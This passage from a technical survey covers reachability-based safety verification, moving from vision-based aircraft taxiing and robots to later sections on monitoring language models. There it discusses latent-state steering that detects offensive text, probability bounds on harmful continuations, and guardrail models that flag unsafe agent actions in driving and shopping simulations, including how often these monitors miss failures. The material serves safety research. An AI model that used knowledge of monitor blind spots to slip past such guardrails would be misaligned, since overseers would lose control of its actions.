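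For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues used their own generator and replaced the benchmark's vision network with a simpler one, which let them decide more than 80 per cent of the cells. In ten hours of GPU time, their program verified 120 cells with the simpler network and 10 with the original, but the original estimated distances more than twice as accurately. They note that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

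### Bounding the estimation error

Another approach leaves the images out and assumes a limit on how wrong the estimated state can be. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, let an opponent choose the estimation error e at every moment. The Hamiltonian for a fixed policy becomes

H = min over e and w of ∇V·f(x, π(x + e), w).

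For a simple steering rule, the analysis can find the worst error exactly. For a neural policy, it uses a verifier to bound the actions that possible errors could cause, then assumes the worst action in that range. This assumption can only enlarge the backward set, apart from the numerical error of the grid.

The error limits for taxiing were based on TaxiNet's errors on simulated test images. With a gentler steering rule than the original, an aircraft that started on the centreline was safe for 20 seconds under limits that covered up to 99.68 per cent of the observed errors, but could leave the runway under limits that covered 99.7 per cent. The method also identified steering rules that remained safe under the wider limits.

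The remaining 0.32 per cent can matter. If the controller used one image per second and large errors occurred independently, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the limits. A single bad estimate might do no harm, but the certificate would no longer cover that run. Large errors may instead occur in groups, since a confusing runway marking stays in view for several images.

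Testing with random errors is a poor substitute for analyzing the worst case. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a rover from each grid state, with random errors, and missed many of the states from which the worst errors lead to a collision.

### Timing, rounding and tests outside simulation

Delays can invalidate a certificate even if every estimate is correct. A pilot flying at 1,000 feet per second who takes five seconds to follow an advisory travels 5,000 feet on the old course, ten times the near-collision distance. The taxiing benchmark updates its steering once a second, but Chakraborty and Bansal model it as reacting continuously. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves almost 0.9 m sideways between updates. An analyst can include a fixed delay by adding the pending action to the state, but this makes the calculation larger.

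Bak and Tran note that rounding errors can also make some network verifiers unsound. Their method avoids this by only running the networks, but it still relies on linear programs, which also use rounded numbers. Akinwande and colleagues recalculate every apparent failure with higher precision before they report it.

All of these studies used simulated vehicles, and none reports a test on a physical vehicle or use by a regulator. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics "unprecedented" and suggested that *Reluplex* might offer a route to certification. Researchers were still proposing routes eight years later, including one in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

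### When the dynamics are uncertain

An analyst who learns the dynamics from data may also be unsure how the vehicle will respond to a command. A Bayesian neural network represents this uncertainty with a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) models the dynamics with such a network and calculates a lower bound on the probability that a given policy reaches a goal within N steps without first entering an unsafe state.

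The exact probability follows from a backward recursion. At step N, V_N(x) is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. At each earlier step, V stays 1 in the goal and 0 in unsafe states, and in every other state

Vₖ(x) = average of Vₖ₊₁(x′) over the next states x′ that the model predicts.

This average has no simple formula, so Wicker and colleagues divide the states into cells and compute a lower bound for each cell. They sample sets of weights, draw a small box around each set, and keep a box only if its weights move every state in the cell to cells with a high enough bound. Suppose the kept boxes hold 95 per cent of the probability and lead only to cells with a bound of at least 0.9. If random noise stays within its assumed range with probability 0.98, the new bound is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84.

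The method was tested over 50 steps on a simulated vehicle with four state variables, using three obstacle courses. About 80 per cent of simulated runs with the learned policies succeeded, but the certified probability averaged about 0.2 over all states. Choosing actions to maximize the certified probability instead raised its average to between 0.60 and 0.79, and at least 94 per cent of simulated runs succeeded. Certifying a policy took about six hours on 90 processors.

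The guarantee holds only for the distribution over weights that the analyst used. Wicker and colleagues estimated this distribution in two ways on one course. The learned policy's average bound was 0.40 with variational inference, a fast approximation, and 0.21 with a slower sampling method. Variational inference tends to underestimate uncertainty, so the higher bound may reflect an overconfident model rather than a safer policy.

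The calculation also draws new weights at every step, although a real vehicle's dynamics usually stay much the same throughout a run. If an aircraft always drifts slightly left, the error builds up until the aircraft leaves the runway. In the model, a drift to the right can cancel a drift to the left from the step before, so the certified probability can be too high for a vehicle with a constant fault.

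## Experiments on legged robots, learned world models and language models

Nearly all policies certified so far are small networks that control systems with at most a dozen state variables. A legged robot usually has more, and a language model has billions of weights. Some researchers replace such a system with a simpler model and prove theorems about that model. Others keep the full system and use the equations of reachability analysis to train a network that estimates how close the system is to failure, but they don't prove that the estimate is correct.

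### Activations that are easy to bound

BernBRS, which Albool and Shoukry presented in November 2026, proves theorems about substitutes. It handles networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials. On an interval from a to b, such a polynomial of degree n has the form

q(z) = Σ (from i = 0 to n) cᵢ · C(n,i)(z − a)ⁱ(b − z)ⁿ⁻ⁱ / (b − a)ⁿ.

The factors that multiply the coefficients cᵢ are never negative and add up to 1, so each value q(z) is a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest. For z² on the interval from −1 to 1, the coefficients are 1, −1 and 1, which gives the range [−1, 1] instead of the true [0, 1]. Splitting the interval at zero gives the coefficients 1, 0, 0 on the left and 0, 0, 1 on the right, which makes the range exact on both halves.

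The coefficients also give two parallel lines that enclose the activation. When the activation is z² and z is between −1 and 1, the lines are the constants −1 and 1, with a gap of 2. When z is between 0 and 1, they are z − 0.5 and z, with a gap of 0.5. Halving an interval typically cuts the gap to about a quarter.

BernBRS divides the inputs into pieces and treats each piece as follows:

1. Forward bounding: it computes a range for every neuron and combines the parallel lines into affine bounds on the output, much as CROWN does.
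2. Backward contraction: it starts from the target and works back through the layers, discarding neuron values that cannot lead there. If a neuron's coefficients never decrease, its activation never decreases either, and bisection turns limits on its output into limits on its input. For z² between 0 and 1, an output of at most 0.25 requires an input of at most 0.5.
3. Classification: it accepts the piece if the bounds place every output in the target, and discards it if they place every output outside.
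4. Gap-driven splitting: it cuts an undecided piece where the cut should tighten the output bounds most. The gap between these bounds is a sum with one term for each neuron, so the algorithm can compare possible cuts without trying them.

A neuron that sums hundreds of inputs could in principle take a wide range of values, but for nearly all network inputs its value is near the middle of that range. BernBRS therefore restricts several neurons at once to within four standard deviations of their means, which it estimates from samples, and puts the rare exceptions in separate pieces. For ten neurons this makes at most 21 pieces, compared with 59,049 if it cut each neuron's range in three independently. As in PREMAP, the result is still correct if the samples are unrepresentative, but it may be looser.

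### The last second before a fall

HalfCheetah, a running robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, has 17 state variables and six motors. Albool and Shoukry trained a policy with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to control it. They then replaced each simulator step with a linear approximation around a recorded run and merged these approximations with the policy into a single network. Each step adds two layers, so 20 steps of 0.05 seconds give a network with 40 layers and 3,360 neurons.

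The robot fell in eight of 50 test runs, and Albool and Shoukry analysed five of these falls. For each fall, they chose a step shortly after it began and defined the target as all states in which the body is tipped by at least 1 radian (57 degrees) at that step. They then searched two boxes around the recorded state at each of the 20 preceding steps. The larger box allowed the pitch to differ from the recorded value by up to 0.16 radians and the forward speed by up to 1.6 m/s. The 200 searches took 12.4 GPU-hours in total.

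Each search divides the box into states certified to reach the target, states certified to miss it and undecided states. Albool and Shoukry plot the certified shares for each number of steps but do not give the values. They report that a baseline with CROWN bounds and guided partitioning did not overtake BernBRS on any of 185 boxes, even when it ran longer.

The target covers a single step, so certifying that the robot stays upright for the whole second would require a separate backward set for each step at which it might fall.

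The theorem also covers only the linear model. In MuJoCo, Albool and Shoukry replayed the sampled states they had certified to fall, but they do not report how many fell, so the replay does not show how well the two models agree. Two other results suggest a mismatch. For one fall, the path used for the linear approximation differed from the recorded states by up to 1.6 times the half-width of the smaller box. In some searches, the linear model's state variables grew to about a million, which is far too large for the angles and speeds of a running robot.

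A proof about MuJoCo would need to bound the linearization error throughout each box. The analysis could then treat that error as a disturbance. Foot contacts make the error hard to bound, because a foot that lands slightly earlier changes the forces abruptly.

### Image classifiers and a distilled language model

The largest networks in the same study are image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. Here the inputs are all images whose pixel values differ from those of a test image by at most 8/255 of the full range. The target requires the network to prefer the correct label by more than a chosen margin, set so that about half of these images qualify. The table gives the share of the qualifying images, by volume, that BernBRS certified for networks with four hidden layers:

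| Images | Training method | 100 neurons per layer | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Limited slopes | 63% | 54% | 48% |
| | Certified training | 70% | 35% | 14% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | Limited slopes | 43% | 45% | 37% |
| | Certified training | 16% | 5% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | Limited slopes | 65% | 52% | 48% |
| | Certified training | 25% | 4% | 2% |

The CROWN baseline certified nothing in any of the 108 image tests, so BernBRS is a clear advance for this type of network. But BernBRS's results become looser as the networks get wider. For the widest CIFAR-10 network with certified training, the outer set contained about 98 per cent of the box, so BernBRS could rule out almost none of it.

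Certified training, which penalizes the worst output over a small box around each training image, made the analysis easier on MNIST only for the narrowest network. The comparison across widths is not entirely fair because Albool and Shoukry trained the wider networks on smaller boxes. For the widest network, the training boxes were about 30 times narrower than the test boxes.

The language experiment uses TinyBERT, a small language model trained to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. A Bernstein network, the "student", replaces TinyBERT's last block and classifier and was trained to imitate them. The student gave the same label as the original TinyBERT on 99.2 per cent of the test sentences.

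In each of 43 sentences, one word could change. The last block receives this word as a list of 312 numbers, and each number could move by up to one standard deviation. Across the 43 sentences, 6,321 real words fell inside the resulting boxes. BernBRS proved that 6,320 of them leave the student's label unchanged and was inconclusive for the other one. TinyBERT also kept its label for all 6,321. One of the certified changes replaces "brutal" with "ruthless" in a sentence that praises an actor's charisma.

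The agreement with TinyBERT is established only for those words, since no theorem bounds the difference between the student and the original. The student's proof also keeps the numbers for all the other words fixed, but in TinyBERT, changing one word alters its neighbours' numbers before they reach the last block.

Only the HalfCheetah experiment includes a feedback loop. In the image and text experiments, an input passes through the network once, and the output does not change the next image or add a word to the sentence. BernBRS therefore computes a preimage under a single function in those experiments.

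### Safety filters in a learned world model

Some failures, such as sweets spilling from a bag, are easy to see but hard to describe with equations. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) train a network, called a world model, to turn camera images into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and to predict the next latent state from z and an action a. A classifier l(z), trained on images labelled by people or a simulator, is negative when a failure is visible.

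The value function then follows the discrete-time version of the Hamilton-Jacobi equation:

V(z) = min{ l(z), max over a of the average of V(z′) }.

Since the maximum runs over all actions, V describes the unavoidable set. A safety filter then checks the value of the predicted next state. Because the equation averages V(z′), it does not guard against the worst prediction.

A latent state can have hundreds of numbers, so reinforcement learning has to approximate V. To make the learning converge, Nakamura and colleagues use a discounted equation with a factor γ slightly below 1:

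V(z) = (1 − γ)l(z) + γ min{ l(z), max over a of the average of V(z′) }.

Discounting makes distant failures look less serious. Suppose l is 1 before a failure and −1 afterwards, and the failure is certain to happen in k steps. Then V = 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, V is positive when the failure is seven or more steps away, so the state counts as safe even if the network solves the equation perfectly. With γ = 0.99, V is positive when the failure is 69 or more steps away. Intervening at a threshold above zero, as Nakamura and colleagues do, gives some protection.

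The first test of the method used a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid solution was available for comparison. The filter received only images and the car's heading. It wrongly labelled 0.3 per cent of all states safe and 2.1 per cent unsafe. Its backup policy avoided a collision from 240 of 250 starting states where this was possible.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter reduced failures from 18 to 10 in 50 runs, and the arm lifted the block in the other 40. A competing filter, set to be cautious, failed in 11 runs and left the task unfinished in another 35.

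The third test used a real Franka robot arm, which had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. One policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it gripped the open bag at the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four runs it spilled only one sweet. Because there were only 15 runs with the filter, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its failure rate is wide, from about 8 to 55 per cent.

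The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but did not prevent spills from some M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

Researchers have since applied learned value functions to humanoid robots. *λ-Reachability* (2026) trains them to predict falls and collisions on simulated and real humanoids. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a camera-based filter that helps a real Unitree G1 humanoid avoid obstacles. The filter runs on a separate computer with a graphics card, and its demonstrations compare the robot's behaviour before and after fine-tuning.

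### When the world model is wrong

A world model can wrongly predict that a dangerous action will end safely. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car entering an unsafe region that was missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would jump out of the region to a safe place, so a filter trained on such predictions would let the car drive in.

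The UNISafe method trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. It adds every prediction with too much disagreement to the unsafe set, so the backup policy also steers away from unfamiliar situations. The test tasks included playing Jenga with a Franka arm.

Seo and colleagues choose the disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, using only familiar data. This guarantees a stated probability that the method classifies a familiar situation as familiar. The guarantee limits false alarms but does not bound how many new dangers the method misses.

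All the networks can also make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model of a car on an ordinary surface, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement between the networks' predictions stayed low, and a car with the UNISafe filter hit an obstacle.

They instead compare each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. If recent errors have mostly been below q, the filter uses the lowest value within that distance of the next predicted state ẑ:

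V̄(ẑ) = min over z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q of V(z).

In the slippery zone the errors grew, V̄ fell, and the filter steered away early enough to avoid the obstacle.

Cao and Bansal also prove an upper bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius q. With settings that look typical (a 10 per cent target for each of two error rates, a step size of 0.05 and 100 time steps), the bound is 39 per cent of the steps. The theorem assumes that the new run resembles the calibration runs, which is doubtful on a newly slippery floor. It also does not bound the number of collisions, because V may be wrong even where the prediction is right. And the program searches for the lowest value by gradient descent, which can miss it.

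A filter also cannot react to anything the encoder leaves out. If the latent state does not record whether a cup is full, a full cup and an empty one get the same value. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites a more encouraging result for barrier functions. The real system stays safe if the filter keeps a margin from the unsafe set proportional to the error of the latent dynamics. Using this result as a certificate would require a proven bound on that error, which recorded data alone cannot provide.

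### Predicting offensive text before it appears

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. This is a feedback loop, and Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat it as a dynamical system:

- The state z is the list of numbers that represents the latest token at the model's 20th layer.
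- The dynamics are the model itself, which always picks the most likely next token.
- The action u is a small change to z, limited in size.
- The unsafe set contains texts to which a separate classifier, trained on tweets, gives a probability of at least 50 per cent of being offensive.

V(z) is the lowest safety score that the text will reach if nobody intervenes. It corresponds to a backprojection set because it describes what this particular model will do. BRT-Align trains a network to estimate V. When the estimate is low, it tries random changes to z and applies the one with the highest estimated value.

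The state z does not fully determine what comes next. The next token depends on the whole text so far, which the model stores in a memory that grows with every token. Karnik and Bansal leave this memory out to keep the state at a fixed size.

They compared BRT-Align with two earlier methods on Llama2-7b, a model with seven billion parameters. SAP, which represents safe text as a polytope, flagged nearly all completions, while RE-Control, which also learns a value function, flagged almost none. The main version of BRT-Align flagged 98.5 per cent of the offensive completions but also 25 per cent of the harmless ones. About 14 per cent of the model's completions on one test set were offensive, and at that rate roughly three in five warnings would be false alarms.

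The warnings came early, after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model. If the model always picks the most likely token, though, a developer can get the exact answer for a single prompt more simply by letting the model finish the text privately and then running the classifier. The learned value mainly saves the time this takes.

For steering, Karnik and Bansal used prompts that had led to offensive text. The table shows how often each method made the completion inoffensive:

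| Model | SAP | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% |
| Llama2-7b | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Ministral-8B | 22% | 38% | 69% |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% |

BRT-Align did best on all five models and was usually faster. But the same classifier defined the unsafe set during training and scored these completions, so the scores don't show whether people would find the text harmless. Some of the text also made little sense, such as a request in one steered Llama2-7b completion for readers to imagine themselves in the shoes of a snowstorm.

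Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, but Karnik and Bansal exclude this for simplicity. The random choice acts as a disturbance, and its set W contains every token the model might pick. Unless the software rules out unlikely tokens, every text has some chance of appearing, so every prompt "may reach" the unsafe set and the usual avoidance certificate is impossible. A useful guarantee has to bound the probability of reaching the unsafe set instead.

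*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines this quantity as the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a given length. Two language models can both refuse a request in a single test yet differ greatly in this probability. The state is the complete text so far, so the dynamics model is exact, but there are too many texts to check. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens. The method therefore examines a limited tree of likely continuations.

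Such a tree can in principle give real bounds on the probability of harm. Suppose the examined continuations have a total probability of 70 per cent, including 2 percentage points for harmful ones. The true probability of harm then lies between 2 and 32 per cent, provided that the examined continuations were correctly judged as harmful or harmless. These bounds apply only to the prompt examined, and users can write other prompts.

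### Guardrails for agents that act

A language-model agent can do harm without writing anything offensive, for example by steering a car into a wall. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, therefore define the unsafe set by outcomes. These are collisions and leaving the road in the driving task, and carts that cost more than the budget in the shopping task. The state is the language model's encoding of a text description of the agent's situation. The action is the text that the agent writes in reply, and a simulator works out what happens next.

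Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a language model with one billion parameters. Reinforcement learning trains it to estimate the best-control value function and to choose recovery actions. On the driving task, the results for each model acting alone were:

| Controller | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
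| Model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came close to the reference although it received only text. The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and GPT-5 used its lowest reasoning setting, so the comparison is weak evidence of what newer models could do.

ReGuard flagged as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own recovery policy could not prevent a failure. An avoidance certificate would have to flag all of them.

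Looking several steps ahead still made a clear difference. Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor that checks only whether the next action causes an immediate failure. Adding a good recovery policy to this monitor hardly increased the number of safe arrivals, because the warnings came too late. In the earlier example of the braking car, such a monitor would give no warning until just before the wall, when even full braking could not prevent a crash.

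In another experiment, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by a second language model. The share of failed drives fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. The prompt already told ReGuard which action was correct, so the experiment mainly tested whether the wording of ReGuard's advice could persuade the driver.

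### What carries over from control theory

These experiments meet the requirements for a certificate to different degrees:

| Work | Transition model | Disturbance | Unsafe set | Proven enclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BernBRS on HalfCheetah | Linear substitute | None | Exact: pitch at one step | Yes, for the substitute |
| Latent safety filters | Learned from recordings | No proven bound | Learned from labelled images | No |
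| BRT-Align | The language model, with its memory left out | None | Score from a text classifier | No |
| ReGuard | Simulator | No worst-case bound | Exact: distance or budget | No |

Language models are easier to analyze than robots in one respect, because the weights and the text so far exactly determine the probability of every next token. However, the unsafe set is harder to define. Defining it as text that a classifier scores above a threshold is precise enough for a proof, but the proof would only show that the score stays below the threshold, not that the text is safe. Language model agents also act on websites and people, and nobody has an exact transition model of either.

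The shopping task is an exception, because its rules are simple enough for an exact solution. The agent may remove at most five items before checkout, and the total must then be within a budget of $50. With k removals left, a cart can still be saved if and only if

total price − price of the k most expensive items ≤ 50.

Suppose a cart costs $98, its two most expensive items cost $30 and $20, and the agent has two removals left. Removing both items brings the total to $48. If the agent removes a $5 item first, the total is $93, and removing the $30 item next only brings it down to $63. The cart is therefore in the unavoidable set after the first removal, although checkout is still one step away.

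A filter could check this inequality before every removal and block any choice that makes the budget unreachable. If the website removes the right items and the prices don't change, a cart that starts outside the unavoidable set would always end within budget, whichever language model is used. In the experiment by Pandya and colleagues, ReGuard and GPT-4o each stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model did so for five.
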